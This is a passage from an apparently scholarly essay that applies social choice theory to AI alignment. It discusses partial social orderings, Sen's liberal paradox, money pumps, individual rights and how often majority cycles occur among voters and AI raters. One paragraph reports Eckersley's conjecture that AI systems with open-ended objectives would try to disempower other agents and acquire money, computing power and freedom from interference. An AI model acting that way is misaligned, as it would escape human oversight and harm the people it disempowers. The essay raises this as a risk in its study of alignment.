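Their example has three voters, each with a different ranking from Mishra's profile. Two voters prefer response 1 to response 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1, so a rule that treats all voters and all options alike has no basis for ranking any pair in this cycle. If all three voters instead put response 3 last and still prefer 1 to 2 by two to one, it is reasonable to rank 1 above 2, although no voter has changed her mind about that pair.

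One rule that fits their model uses a relation called covering. Option A covers option B if A beats B and every option that beats A also beats B. If "beats" means winning a simple majority, this rule matches the majority preferences whenever they form an ordering, and gives no ranking for Mishra's original profile, where the majority preferences cycle.

A simple majority falls short of general agreement, but the definition also works with higher thresholds. With 70%, response 2 covers response 3, because no response beats 2. Response 3 doesn't cover response 1, because 2 beats 3 but does not beat 1. This leaves a partial ordering with only one ranking, 2 > 3. The covering relation is transitive for every profile, because if A covers B and B covers C, then A beats C, and anything that beats A also beats B and therefore C. The rule also respects unanimity, because when everyone prefers A to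 B, every voter who prefers a third option to A also prefers it to B.

Korinek and Balwit could therefore base a partial ordering on less than unanimous agreement without creating an oligarchy. However, the ranking of responses 3 and 1 would then depend on opinions about response 2, which gives people some opportunity to manipulate it. That seems a smaller drawback than giving every individual a veto.

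Okumura goes further and recovers a full ordering. At each threshold from a simple majority upwards, he uses transitivity to fill gaps in the results and treats the options in a cycle as tied. He then looks for rankings consistent with the results at every threshold, and proves that at least one always exists. On Mishra's profile, the ranking is 2 > 3 > 1, which overrules the 55 voters who prefer response 1 to response 2. The method gives an AI system complete instructions, but some of them lack anything like general agreement.

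### Objectives that leave room for doubt

Eckersley recommends partial or uncertain objectives because even one person may hold ethical principles that contradict one another in a cycle. He thinks such a person may be torn between two options rather than indifferent. A small improvement to one option may then fail to settle the choice, although it would if she were indifferent.

Eckersley proves that if a partial ordering contradicts none of the principles in such a cycle, it must leave at least two of them unsatisfied. The three majorities in Mishra's profile show why, if we treat them as principles. An ordering that contains both 1 > 2 and 2 > 3 must, by transitivity, contain 1 > 3, which contradicts the majority for 3 over 1. Any other two of the majorities likewise contradict the third. A partial ordering that contradicts none of them can therefore contain only one, such as 2 > 3.

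His other proposal is to assign probabilities to full orderings. Every full ordering violates at least one principle in a cycle of n principles, so the principles' probabilities of being violated must add up to at least 100%, and at least one principle must have a probability of 1/n or more. In Mishra's profile, giving each of the three blocs' rankings a probability of one-third keeps every majority's probability of being violated to one-third, because each ranking violates a different majority.

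Probabilities give a system more guidance than a gap in the ordering does. Eckersley suggests that a system could take the action most likely to be best if that action leads the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise request supervision. But the number of people who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. If 55 voters prefer response 1 to response 2 on a factual question, that may be some evidence that response 1 is better. On a question of taste, there may be no correct answer to assign a probability to.

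Eckersley also hopes that uncertainty would make powerful AI systems less dangerous. He conjectures that systems with certain and open-ended objectives will nearly always try to disempower other agents, who might get in their way. He suggests that systems with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only agents that probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither conjecture, and there is reason to doubt the second, because money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any objective. A system with uncertain objectives may therefore still try to acquire them.

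### Acting where the ordering is silent

Eckersley thinks the largest difficulty with partial orderings is deciding how to act when a choice is ethically uncertain. A system could do nothing, ask for human supervision, choose at random, search for a clearly better action, treat the unranked options as equally good or, if it is very capable, do research to break the tie. He concedes that none of these is ideal.

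Korinek and Balwit's definition, taken literally, allows any option that society doesn't rank below an available alternative. They welcome this freedom where society agrees that operators should have it, as when firms design products or compete in a market. In other cases, they expect any choice to be contentious and rely on governance to establish a social preference.

Until governance does so, the operator benefits from the disagreement, because the definition leaves more to the operator as society disagrees more. Suppose that 60% of people object to Mark's engagement model and 40% like it. Under a standard that requires near-universal agreement, the model does not violate social alignment, and Mark can run it as he pleases.

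One option is to keep the status quo unless a supermajority wants to change it. Constitutions often have this rule, and *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) gives two reasons for it: it protects existing arrangements from accidental majorities, and it stops those arrangements from cycling. With a 70% threshold, voters who start with response 1 in Mishra's profile can replace it with 3 and then replace 3 with 2. They stop there because only 55 voters want to go back to 1. With a 75% threshold, they stay with response 1.

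The result can thus depend on the starting point. When the status quo is the default, a group that can block a social ranking can also block change, so a minority of 26 can preserve an arrangement that the other 74 want to replace. This default also gives no guidance when a chatbot receives a new question, because there is no existing answer to keep.

A chatbot can refuse to answer, but people rank refusal along with the other options. If everybody prefers each of the three responses to a refusal, then refusing contradicts a unanimous preference and violates social alignment. A system that allocates kidneys has even less room to refuse, because if it doesn't choose a recipient, a usable organ goes to nobody.

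**Referring the matter to people** works best when the decision can wait and someone has legitimate authority to make it. A legislature or medical board can set the rules for allocating kidneys before the system runs, and a user can choose between styles of poem. But asking "a human" usually means asking the operator's staff, who may have no better claim than the system to speak for society. Eckersley adds that human supervisors often miss important ethical principles, and that people can be too reluctant to question automated advice.

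### Money pumps and how to avoid them

A series of permitted choices can lead to a bad result. Under the 75% threshold, for example, society ranks response 2 above response 3 and makes no other comparison. A system using response 2 is therefore allowed to switch to response 1, and then from 1 to 3. It ends up with a response that 75 of the 100 voters consider worse than the one it started with.

Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump when someone uses it to make an agent pay for trades that leave the agent worse off by its own standards. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* uses such cases to argue that rationality requires complete preferences. If he is right, a system that acts on Korinek and Balwit's partial ordering is irrational, even if that ordering accurately reflects what people agree on.

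In one reply, *There are no coherence theorems* argues that money-pump arguments need substantive assumptions, at least one of which is probably false. The disputed assumption is that an agent should choose based only on what can still happen, regardless of what it has already turned down. An agent that remembers giving up response 2 can refuse response 3 for that reason. It still has no preference between 1 and 3, and might have accepted 3 if 2 had never been available.

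In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen proposes a formal rule for agents with incomplete preferences. The agent considers whole plans instead of just the next step, which is meant to keep it from foreseeably leaving itself worse off. A commenter on the article objects that the agent still narrows its options, only all at once when it adopts a plan. The worry is that an agent that protects itself this way will end up behaving much as if its preferences were complete.

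When a system serves a whole society, letting its first choices restrict its later ones raises a question of authority, because the order in which requests happen to arrive may settle matters that society has left open. A chatbot that holds millions of separate conversations also can't easily keep track of its earlier choices. Its developer can partly make up for this by comparing each new version with all the earlier ones. If she compares it only with the last version, one release may replace response 2 with response 1, and the next may replace response 1 with response 3.

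Another way to avoid money pumps is to complete the ranking in advance. Okumura's procedure puts first any option that no other option is ranked above, then chooses the second in the same way from those left, and so on. This works whenever the agreed rankings contain no cycle, and it can produce every full ordering that respects them. If there are three options and society agrees only on 2 > 3, the possible results are 1 > 2 > 3, 2 > 1 > 3 and 2 > 3 > 1.

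A reward model that gives each option a single score has to compare every pair of options, including pairs that society has not ranked. *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If we give equal scores to the toppings she does not rank, anchovy gets the same score as both pepperoni and mushroom. Pepperoni and mushroom then have equal scores, which contradicts her preference for pepperoni.

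A system trained on such scores can still be socially aligned, since Korinek and Balwit's definition forbids only choices that contradict general agreement. Developers can therefore use the partial ordering to test a system's behavior without giving it incomplete preferences. But if society agrees only on 2 > 3, the rankings 1 > 2 > 3 and 2 > 3 > 1 both pass the test, and they lead to different responses. The developer chooses between them unless society has given that choice to someone else.

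## Whether individual rights can settle what society leaves open

A society can leave two options unranked and still agree on who should choose between them. Neighbours may disagree about whether pink walls look better than white ones but agree that each householder decides for her own house. Rights assign choices in this way, so they might fill some of the gaps in a partial ordering that the operator would otherwise have to fill.

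Citing Korinek and Balwit's chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2024), Reddy reads them as proposing that AI systems respect fundamental rights "as a fallback" when social preferences give no clear guidance. In the text that Korinek and Balwit prepared for the Handbook and released in May 2022, however, rights are a common way for a society to express what its members already agree on. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights records such an agreement among the countries that adopted it, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds newer entitlements, such as the right to be forgotten. Where society disagrees, Korinek and Balwit turn to governance or to an agreement to give operators freedom, not to rights.

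On this account, rights are part of the partial ordering and don't fill its gaps. Reddy's version is still worth examining because people often agree on who should decide even when they disagree on what to decide. Reddy himself rejects it because of the theorem by Sen that Mishra applied to AI.

### Sen's theorem

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from a common complaint that majority voting is illiberal. For example, whether you sleep on your back or your belly should be up to you, even if most people have a view about it. To express this idea, Sen calls a person decisive over two options if society never chooses the one she likes less while the other is available. Her protected domain is the set of pairs over which she has a right to be decisive.

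Sen proved that no rule can do all of the following:

- give a result for every preference profile;
- satisfy the Pareto condition;
- give at least two people a protected domain of at least one pair each.

To see why, suppose the options are w, x, y and z. Ann is decisive over x and y, and Bob over z and w. Ann ranks the options w > x > y > z, Bob ranks them y > z > w > x, and everyone else agrees with them that w is better than x and y is better than z. Ann's right excludes y, and Bob's right excludes w. Because everyone prefers w to x and y to z, the Pareto condition excludes x and z, so no option is left for society to choose.

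The theorem makes weaker assumptions than Arrow's. It does not use independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it requires only that society can always choose something, not that the social ranking be transitive or complete. Korinek and Balwit therefore do not avoid it by replacing a full ordering with a partial one.

### The prude, the lewd and the book

In Sen's example, two people, whom he calls Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would prefer that Prude had to read it.

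| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Second choice | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Third choice | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Whether Prude reads a book is his own affair, and he would rather nobody read this one than read it himself, so his right excludes "Prude reads it". By the same reasoning, Lewd's right excludes "Nobody reads it". That leaves "Lewd reads it", but both would rather Prude read it, so the Pareto condition excludes that option too.

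Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, object that sharing out a single copy is an allocation problem, not a pair of private decisions. They are right about the single-copy story, but the conflict can remain with two copies. Suppose Prude now ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as nobody reading, Prude alone, Lewd alone, and both reading. Lewd ranks them as both reading, Prude alone, Lewd alone, and nobody reading. Whatever the other does, Prude would rather not read and Lewd would rather read. If each exercises the right to choose, Lewd alone reads, although both would prefer that Prude alone did.

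The conflict arises because Prude and Lewd each care about what the other reads. If each cared only about his own reading, both would be fully satisfied with Lewd alone reading the book. Instead, both prefer that Prude read it rather than Lewd, because Prude would read it to keep it from Lewd, and Lewd would give it up to have Prude read it.

The economists Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham replied that liberalism includes no general view about cases where one person's choice affects another's welfare. Sen (1971), in a paper also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, answered that this kind of liberalism would protect a person's freedom only as long as nobody objected to what she did. It would require nothing beyond the Pareto condition, and he called it an "empty box".

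The same issue arises for social alignment, which takes into account everyone a system affects. If a stranger's distaste for what someone asks a chatbot counts as an externality, no conversation is private. A society that wants private conversations has to decide that some effects on other people do not count.

### Three statements about a political party

Mishra adapts Sen's example to AI. Two raters, A and B, compare three possible outputs about a political party called X:

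1. X is fascist.
2. X is not fascist.
3. X has a complicated agenda that fits neither description.

Rater A is strongly against the party but would rather stay neutral than reveal her politics, so she ranks the outputs 3 > 1 > 2. Rater B does not mind revealing his politics and ranks them 2 > 3 > 1. In Mishra's profile of a hundred voters, 25 share A's ranking and 45 share B's.

Mishra's example, as printed, contains no conflict. Mishra lets B decide between outputs 1 and 3 and between outputs 2 and 3. The result is B's own ranking, 2 > 3 > 1, which respects the only preference A and B share, for 3 over 1. The theorem requires that two people have rights, but A has no protected domain in the example. Mishra is also wrong that taking the output from one rater alone would break the Pareto condition, because one person's favourite cannot be an option that everybody ranks below another.

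The conflict appears if A is decisive over outputs 1 and 2, and B over outputs 2 and 3. A's right then excludes output 2, B's right excludes output 3, and their shared preference for 3 over 1 excludes output 1. Society ranks 1 above 2, 2 above 3, and 3 above 1, the same cycle that the majorities form in the larger profile. The corrected example is the case of the book with A as Lewd, B as Prude, and output 3 as Prude reading the book.

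Adding one rater from the bloc of 30, with the ranking 1 > 2 > 3, would remove this conflict. The preference for 3 over 1 would no longer be unanimous, and the two rights together would select output 1. A large population will nearly always include such a person. But Korinek and Balwit relax unanimity to near-universal agreement, so one dissenter in a thousand would make no difference. Their relaxed standard lets society rank more pairs, but it also creates more agreements that can conflict with rights.

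It is hard to see why A or B should have these rights. Sen's condition is about liberty only if the two options differ solely in something private to the person who decides, as Mishra himself says when he introduces it. Whether a widely used model calls a party fascist is not private to A or B, and the party's members have a better claim to be consulted than either of them. Whether A reveals her own politics is private to her, and a developer can protect that by removing names from the labels.

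A and B may also mean different things by "fascist". The philosopher Hun Chung has generalised Sen's theorem to people who describe and understand the same events differently. He found that rights can still conflict with the Pareto condition in such cases, the science blog Mapping Ignorance reports.

### Giving up a right, or a preference

In 1974 Gibbard proposed to reconcile rights with the Pareto condition by letting people waive their rights. Karni's *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* describes the rights in Gibbard's system as alienable. Roughly, a person's right lapses if using it would lead, through other people's rights and unanimous preferences, to something she likes no better than the option she wanted to exclude. Prude has a right to leave the book unread. If he uses it, Lewd will use his own right to read the book, which Prude likes even less than reading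 it himself. Prude's right therefore lapses, and he reads the book.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), likewise describes Lewd and Prude as agreeing that only Prude will read the book. If they really agreed, the result is hard to call illiberal. But the agreement might not last, because once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather not read it. Only someone watching him at home could make sure he did.

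A rule that calculates when rights lapse is risky for AI because it does not need an actual agreement. The system would need information on how people rank each other's private affairs, and it would then override a person's right on the ground that she would have given it up. Millions of strangers who use the same chatbot can't bargain with one another, so the operator would do the calculation, and it may have its own reasons to set the right aside. Explicit consent avoids this problem if users can refuse without losing the service.

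Sen would rather limit the Pareto condition than individual rights. His 1976 proposal, which Suzumura (2007) reconstructs in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, distinguishes the preferences people have from those they want society to count. A "liberal" in Sen's sense wants society to count only those of his preferences that fit with what others prefer within their own protected domains. He never has to give up his preferences about his own affairs.

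The two rights rank "Lewd reads the book" above "Nobody reads it", and "Nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". If Lewd is a liberal, he will not press his wish that Prude should read the book, because it conflicts with that ranking. The two then no longer both want the preference for Prude reading to count, and Lewd reads the book. Sen proved that one liberal is enough to remove the conflict for every set of individual preferences, however large the society.

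His result assumes that the rights do not conflict with one another. Suppose A is decisive over outputs 1 and 2, B over 2 and 3, and a third rater over 3 and 1. Their rights could then produce a cycle even without the Pareto condition. Suzumura calls a set of rights coherent if this cannot happen.

He also allows for people who want to be liberal but do not know which of their preferences to set aside. A well-informed umpire decides for them. An AI developer could do something similar on a modest scale by asking raters what they want in their own conversations and ignoring what they want in other people's.

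Sen's remedy, however, has an absurd result in the party example. If either rater is a liberal, their shared preference for 3 over 1 drops out, the two rights give 1 > 2 > 3, and the model's answer is that X is fascist. Both raters would prefer the answer that the party's agenda is complicated. Gibbard's rule does better. B's right to have 2 instead of 3 lapses because A's right would turn 2 into 1, so the model gives the neutral answer. Although the two examples have the same structure, Sen's remedy seems right for the book and wrong for the party. The difference is that what Lewd reads is his own affair, so Prude's opinion of it can reasonably be set aside.

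### Rights as limits and as permitted moves

The philosopher Robert Nozick denied that rights belong in a social ranking. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people exercise their rights first, which fixes some features of the world, and that society can rank only the possibilities that remain. With two copies of the book, Prude decides not to read and Lewd decides to read, so society has nothing left to rank. This outcome still conflicts with the Pareto condition, since both would prefer "Prude alone", but Nozick gives rights priority.

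Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura developed a related view in 1992, using Gibbard's example about shirts. Two people each own a white shirt and a blue one, and each has the right to choose which to wear. The first is a conformist and the second wants to be different. The table lists the conformist's shirt first in each outcome.

| | Conformist | Non-conformist |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | White, white | Blue, white |
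| Second choice | Blue, blue | White, blue |
| Third choice | Blue, white | White, white |
| Fourth choice | White, blue | Blue, blue |

Suppose that neither knows anything about the other's preferences or choice, and that both play safe by avoiding their worst outcomes. The conformist wears blue and the non-conformist wears white. On Sen's definition, this may violate the conformist's right, because he prefers "white, white", which differs from "blue, white" only in his own shirt. Yet he chose his shirt freely, and few people would say that anyone had violated his right to do so. If both were decisive over every pair of outcomes that differed only in their own shirt, all four outcomes would violate somebody's right.

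Pattanaik and Xu trace the difficulty to a remnant of social rationality in Sen's definition. Under that definition, if society must reject an outcome when choosing between two, it must also reject that outcome from every larger set that contains both. A planner's choices might reasonably meet this requirement, but there is no reason to expect the same of outcomes that result from several people's separate decisions. Buchanan similarly objected that Arrow asked a society to be rational in the way a single person is.

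Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura therefore describe rights as permitted moves in a game. The rules specify what each person may do and what others must not do to her. Her right is respected as long as everyone follows these rules, whatever the outcome, even if she dislikes it.

This is a better description of what people usually mean by a right, and it fits Korinek and Balwit's examples. Under the GDPR, a person may ask a company for the data it holds about her, and the company must supply it. One can tell whether the company has done so without knowing how she ranks complete descriptions of society.

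The three economists believe that Sen's conflict persists under virtually every plausible concept of individual rights, as they write in the paper reprinted by Suzumura. *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes* (Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini, 1997) sets out conditions under which rights of this kind conflict with the Pareto condition. The case of the two copies is a game in which this conflict occurs. Not reading is Prude's best move whatever Lewd does, and reading is Lewd's best move whatever Prude does, so both make permitted moves and reach an outcome that both like less than another.

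Sen's main answer, in 1992, was that the game leaves open how a society decides which moves to permit. To decide whether people may smoke in a shared room, we ask what the smoke does to the others, so we have to consider outcomes again. An AI developer has to ask the same kind of question when deciding whether a chatbot should answer questions about a named private citizen. The decision depends on what people are likely to do with the answers, and the quality of any list of permitted moves depends on the reasoning behind it.

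Pattanaik and Xu add that one often cannot describe the permitted moves without mentioning motives. An employer may dismiss a worker for many reasons, but not because of her religion. An AI company may close accounts for fraud or abuse, but a right to criticise the company would mean little if it could close accounts because of criticism. An auditor who sees only that the company closed an account cannot tell whether it violated that right.

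### Which AI outputs rights can settle

The most promising approach for AI is to treat rights as limits or as permitted moves, because a developer can then apply them without knowing how people rank each other's affairs. One way is to write the limits down before training begins. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* contrasts RLHF with constitutional AI, in which people supply a list of high-level principles. Rights fit naturally on such a list. But people may disagree about the principles too, so somebody still has to decide which rights to include and how far they extend.

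Supporters of this approach should openly accept that rights will sometimes prevent an outcome everybody would prefer, and that the system must then leave people to their own choices. This is a problem for Korinek and Balwit, who say a system violates social alignment when it picks an option that society generally agrees is worse. People may agree both that each person should choose her own reading and that a particular person should have chosen differently. Korinek and Balwit do not say which agreement takes priority, but it must be the one about who decides if rights are to mean anything.

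Rights can settle only those questions in which one person has a special claim to decide. A kidney patient may refuse an organ, but no patient has a right to choose who receives it, so rights leave the allocation rule open. Rights also leave open what a single public statement about a party should say. On Mark's social network, by contrast, a right to choose how one's own feed is sorted could settle whether a user sees posts sorted by predicted engagement or by an editor's judgement, without society having to rank the two.

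Even there, it is unclear where the private domain ends. If millions of people choose the engagement feed and politics becomes more polarised, those who chose the editor's feed have to live with the result. Their complaint is more substantial than Prude's distaste for Lewd's reading, because the polarisation affects their own lives. Someone has to decide how large such effects must be before a user's choice stops being only her own business, and that threshold cannot be derived from the right to choose a feed.

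### Whether every model is misaligned with every user

Mishra draws much stronger conclusions from Sen's theorem. He infers that any AI system built using RLHF "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension", and that no democratic method can let more than one rater build her private ethical preferences into the model.

The inference fails at several points. Sen proved that no rule can respect two people's rights and the Pareto condition in *every* profile, but a rule can respect both in many profiles. If all the users have the same ranking, a model that follows it is aligned with all of them. The same is true if each user cares only about her own conversations and the model adapts to each user.

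Even when individual rights conflict with the Pareto condition, the theorem does not force the system to violate anyone's private preferences. The system can respect all the rights and give up the Pareto condition, as happens when Lewd reads the book. This outcome goes against Prude and Lewd's shared preference that Prude read it instead, but each of them holds that preference because of what the other reads.

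If the system instead violates a right, it may still satisfy some users. In the corrected party example, a model that gives output 3 goes against B's protected preference for output 2 but gives A her first choice. The theorem could show at most that the model is misaligned with somebody, not with every user.

Mishra's own example shows that the conflict in Sen's theorem is unlikely in ordinary cases. A student using a conversational agent in class may not want to encounter language she considers racist. If the agent avoids such language with her, and does the same for any other student who asks, it respects each student's private preference. Sen's conflict would arise only if the students cared enough about the language in each other's conversations to give up what they wanted in their own. Reddy similarly overstates the theorem when he writes that respecting several users' rights "inevitably"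 conflicts with Pareto efficiency.

Mishra may still be right that models trained on pooled feedback often override private preferences, but the reason is simpler. Under standard RLHF, no rater has a protected domain in which her own preference decides. If 900 of 1,000 raters like a teasing tone and the other 100 find it humiliating, the reward model will favour teasing, even though how a chatbot addresses someone in her own conversation is a good candidate for a right. This would happen even if nobody had preferences about other people's conversations, because the training combines all the ratings into one decision for the whole group. Sen's theorem does not prevent a developer from correcting this by letting each user choose the tone for herself.

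## How much people agree, and how often majorities cycle

Individual rights do not settle questions that need one answer for everybody, so a developer who wants social alignment still has to combine people's preferences on those questions. How hard this is in practice depends on how often majorities cycle and how much people agree, neither of which follows from Arrow's theorem.

### Cycles among random rankings

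The simplest way to estimate how often majorities cycle is to assume that each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking, independently of the others. With three voters and three options, the majorities cycle only if the voters hold the three rankings in Mishra's profile, one each, or the reverses of those three. Each set of rankings can be assigned to the voters in six ways, so 12 of the 216 possible profiles, or 5.6%, produce a cycle.

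More voters raise the chance only a little. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari, in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, review the formulas for an unlimited number of voters. With three options, the chance that one of them beats both others is 3/4 + (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3), or 91.2%. That leaves 8.8% for a cycle. Adding options has a much larger effect:

| Options | Chance that no option beats all the others |
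|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8% |
| 4 | 17.5% |
| 5 | 25.1% |
| 7 | 36.9% |

As the number of options grows without limit, this chance approaches 100%.

The table leaves out profiles in which one option beats all the others but some of the losers form a cycle. Such a profile has a clear winner but no full ordering. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that with three or more raters, the probability of at least one cycle anywhere among a language model's responses approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

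If three raters each rank 300 responses at random, and the responses are divided into 100 separate groups of three, each group has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle, independently of the others. The chance that no group forms a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%.

Liu and colleagues proved that if there are no ties, a reward model can assign scores that agree with every majority unless the majorities contain a cycle. They also showed that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three responses, so an auditor who has compared every pair needs to check only groups of three.

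### Why the random estimates mislead

If all rankings are equally likely, every contest is an exact tie in the population the voters are drawn from, so each majority depends on who happens to vote. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections (2018)* examines large electorates in which all the contests end nearly tied. With three options, the results behave like three independent coin tosses. Two of the eight possible combinations are cycles, so the chance of a cycle rises from 8.8% to about 25%.

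Liu and colleagues also allow some responses to be better than others. In their model, a rater builds her ranking from the top, and her chance of choosing a response next is proportional to its weight. She therefore prefers a response with weight 2 to one with weight 1 two times out of three. With a fixed number of raters, cycles still become almost certain as the number of responses grows, provided the weights stay within fixed limits. But if the weights all differ and the developer asks enough people about a given set of responses, the majority will favour the response with the higher weight in every pair, and the cycles will disappear. The theorem therefore gives reason to worry about small panels of raters, but it does not show that the preferences of the wider population cycle.

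A small panel can also hide a real cycle. Suppose a developer draws three raters at random from a large population divided like Mishra's profile. The panel's majorities cycle only if one rater comes from each bloc, which happens about 20% of the time. Otherwise at least two raters share a ranking, and the panel's majorities follow it. The developer would usually see a coherent ordering even though the population's majorities cycle.

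Other assumptions give different probabilities. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis (2012)* treats every way of dividing a large electorate among the six rankings of three options as equally likely, and finds a 1 in 16 chance of a cycle. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner (2022)* shows that an overall winner is much rarer under some distributions of rankings than when every ranking is equally likely. A large electorate split evenly among Mishra's three rankings is almost certain to produce a cycle.

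Models of political opinion tend to produce fewer cycles. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice (2015)* reports simulations with 15 voters whose preferences depend on their distance from the options in a space of opinions. One option beat all the others 98% of the time when there were three options, and 59% of the time when there were 50.

### Why a shared line prevents cycles

Black's result, that majorities never cycle when preferences are single-peaked, has a short proof. Suppose that five possible answers to a question run from the most cautious, A, to the most permissive, E, and that each of 101 raters likes answers less the further they lie from her favourite. The proof has three steps:

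1. Arrange the raters by their favourite answers, from cautious to permissive, and find the 51st. Suppose her favourite is C.
2. Compare C with D or E. The 51st rater and the 50 before her all have favourites at C or on its cautious side, so they all prefer C. In a contest with A or B, the 51st rater and the 50 after her prefer C. C therefore wins every contest with at least 51 votes.
3. Remove C. The remaining answers still lie on a line, and every rater still likes them less the further they lie from her favourite among them. The same reasoning finds an answer that beats the other three, and repeating it gives a full ordering.

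Not everyone has to fit the pattern for a majority cycle to end. In Mishra's profile, the cycle ends if six voters change their minds.

The proof does fail when people judge answers by several features and disagree about which matters most. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity (2026)* uses this to build cyclic training data from UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses per prompt and separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. It selects three responses so that A beats B on one quality, B beats C on another and C beats A on a third. Preference models can learn these cycles, although one type failed when limited to two dimensions. Because the paper builds its cycles deliberately, the experiment doesn't measure how often people's preferences form them.

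### Evidence from elections

Ranked ballots make it possible to count how often a candidate beats every rival head to head. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, did this for three collections of elections:

| Elections | Number | Average candidates | Average voters | Elections in which nobody beats every rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 2 |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 14 |
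| Australia | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 0 |

Only 16 of the 1,936 elections, or 0.8%, lack such a winner, and some of those 16 may involve ties rather than cycles.

Both American cycles had narrow margins. In a 2021 Minneapolis council election with roughly 10,000 voters, the three leading candidates beat one another in a circle by 225, 73 and 15 votes. Eight voters could have ended the cycle by reversing their preference between the two candidates separated by 15 votes. In a 2022 Oakland school board election, the margins were 557, 299 and 46. The cycle in Mishra's profile is much more robust, because its narrowest majority leads by 10 votes in 100.

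Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 polls from an online voting service, of which only 73.6% had an option that beat all the others. These polls were much smaller, and those with a winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots, which is closer to a panel of AI raters than to a public election. Small polls also produce more ties. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, found cycles in an earlier set of its polls, in 17% of those with at least ten votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300. A developer who finds cycles in a small panel should therefore ask more people before concluding that society's preferences are incoherent.

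How often majorities cycle also depends on what is being ranked. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections (2022)* covers a broader range of rankings, including sports results. One option beats all the others in 86% of these cases, but in only 37% of the city rankings. Ties explain part of the gap, but even setting them aside, every option loses to some other option in about 6% of all the cases and 35% of the city rankings, which is possible only if there is a cycle.

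Political elections may also produce unusually few cycles, because parties choose the candidates and voters often place them on a left-right scale. Nobody narrows down a language model's possible responses in this way, and they far outnumber the candidates on a ballot. A low rate of cycles among six candidates is good evidence about choosing from a short list of policies for an AI system, but weaker evidence about ranking everything the system might write.

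Reasonable voting rules can also pick different winners when there is no cycle. In the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, Kurt Wright would have won by plurality, and Bob Kiss won under the run-off system then in use. Andy Montroll would have beaten either of them head to head. Such cases seem to be uncommon, since *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022 (2023)* finds that American run-offs almost always elect the candidate who beats all the others head to head.

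### Measuring how far a rule falls short

Arrow's conditions are pass or fail, so a rule fails a condition whether it breaks it on a single odd profile or constantly. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) replaces two of the conditions with scores from 0 to 1. They present this partly as a reply to Mishra, who showed that no rule is perfect but not how close a rule can come.

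They use a stability score in place of independence. To calculate it, they remove each option in turn, apply the rule again, and count the swaps of neighbouring options needed to turn the old ranking of the remaining options into the new one. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the total number of swaps to the largest possible number.

The majority score extends the Pareto condition. It depends on M, the smallest share of voters who agree with the final ranking on any pair of options. The score is 1 if M is at least half and M/(1 − M) otherwise, so it is 0 if the ranking reverses a unanimous preference.

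On Mishra's profile, the scores are as follows:

| Rule | Ranking | Stability | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 2 > 3 > 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Plurality | 2 > 1 > 3 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Run-off | 1 > 2 > 3 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

The Borda ranking has the highest majority score possible for this profile, 0.82, because every ranking must contradict at least one of the three majorities and the Borda ranking contradicts only the narrowest. The other two rules both place response 1 above response 3, although 70 voters prefer response 3.

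Sana and colleagues applied five rules to 1,070 Scottish elections, and the Borda rule most often scored highest on both stability and respect for majorities. In one Renfrewshire ward in 2022, it scored 0.93 for stability and 1 for majorities, while the single transferable vote, which Scotland uses, scored 0.73 and 0.44. A majority score of 0.44 means that the ranking placed one candidate above another when only about 31% of voters preferred that order and 69% preferred the reverse. The comparison is slightly unfair to the single transferable vote, which is meant to fill several seats, not to rank all the candidates.

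This is encouraging for standard reward models, which follow the Borda rule under ideal conditions. But a Scottish ward has only a few candidates from each party, while a sample of model responses may contain many near-copies, which distort Borda rankings. Sana and colleagues also caution that stability and respect for majorities may conflict with other aims, such as giving large minorities some influence.

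### Raters of AI outputs

Few studies have directly measured cycles among people who judge AI outputs. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) did so for images in *TASTE*, with ten professional graphic designers in two groups of five. For each prompt, every designer in a group compared four images from different models, two at a time. The groups judged nine criteria between them, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts for each.

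None of the designers' individual rankings contained a cycle, which supports Mishra's assumption that each person has a full ordering, at least over four images. The groups' majorities did cycle on some prompts, but at rates no higher than the about 21.1% expected if the designers had ranked the images at random. The designers agreed only moderately, though more than chance would explain. Their agreement was close to what the researchers found in rankings of sushi and of films, and lower than in judgments of photo-style images.

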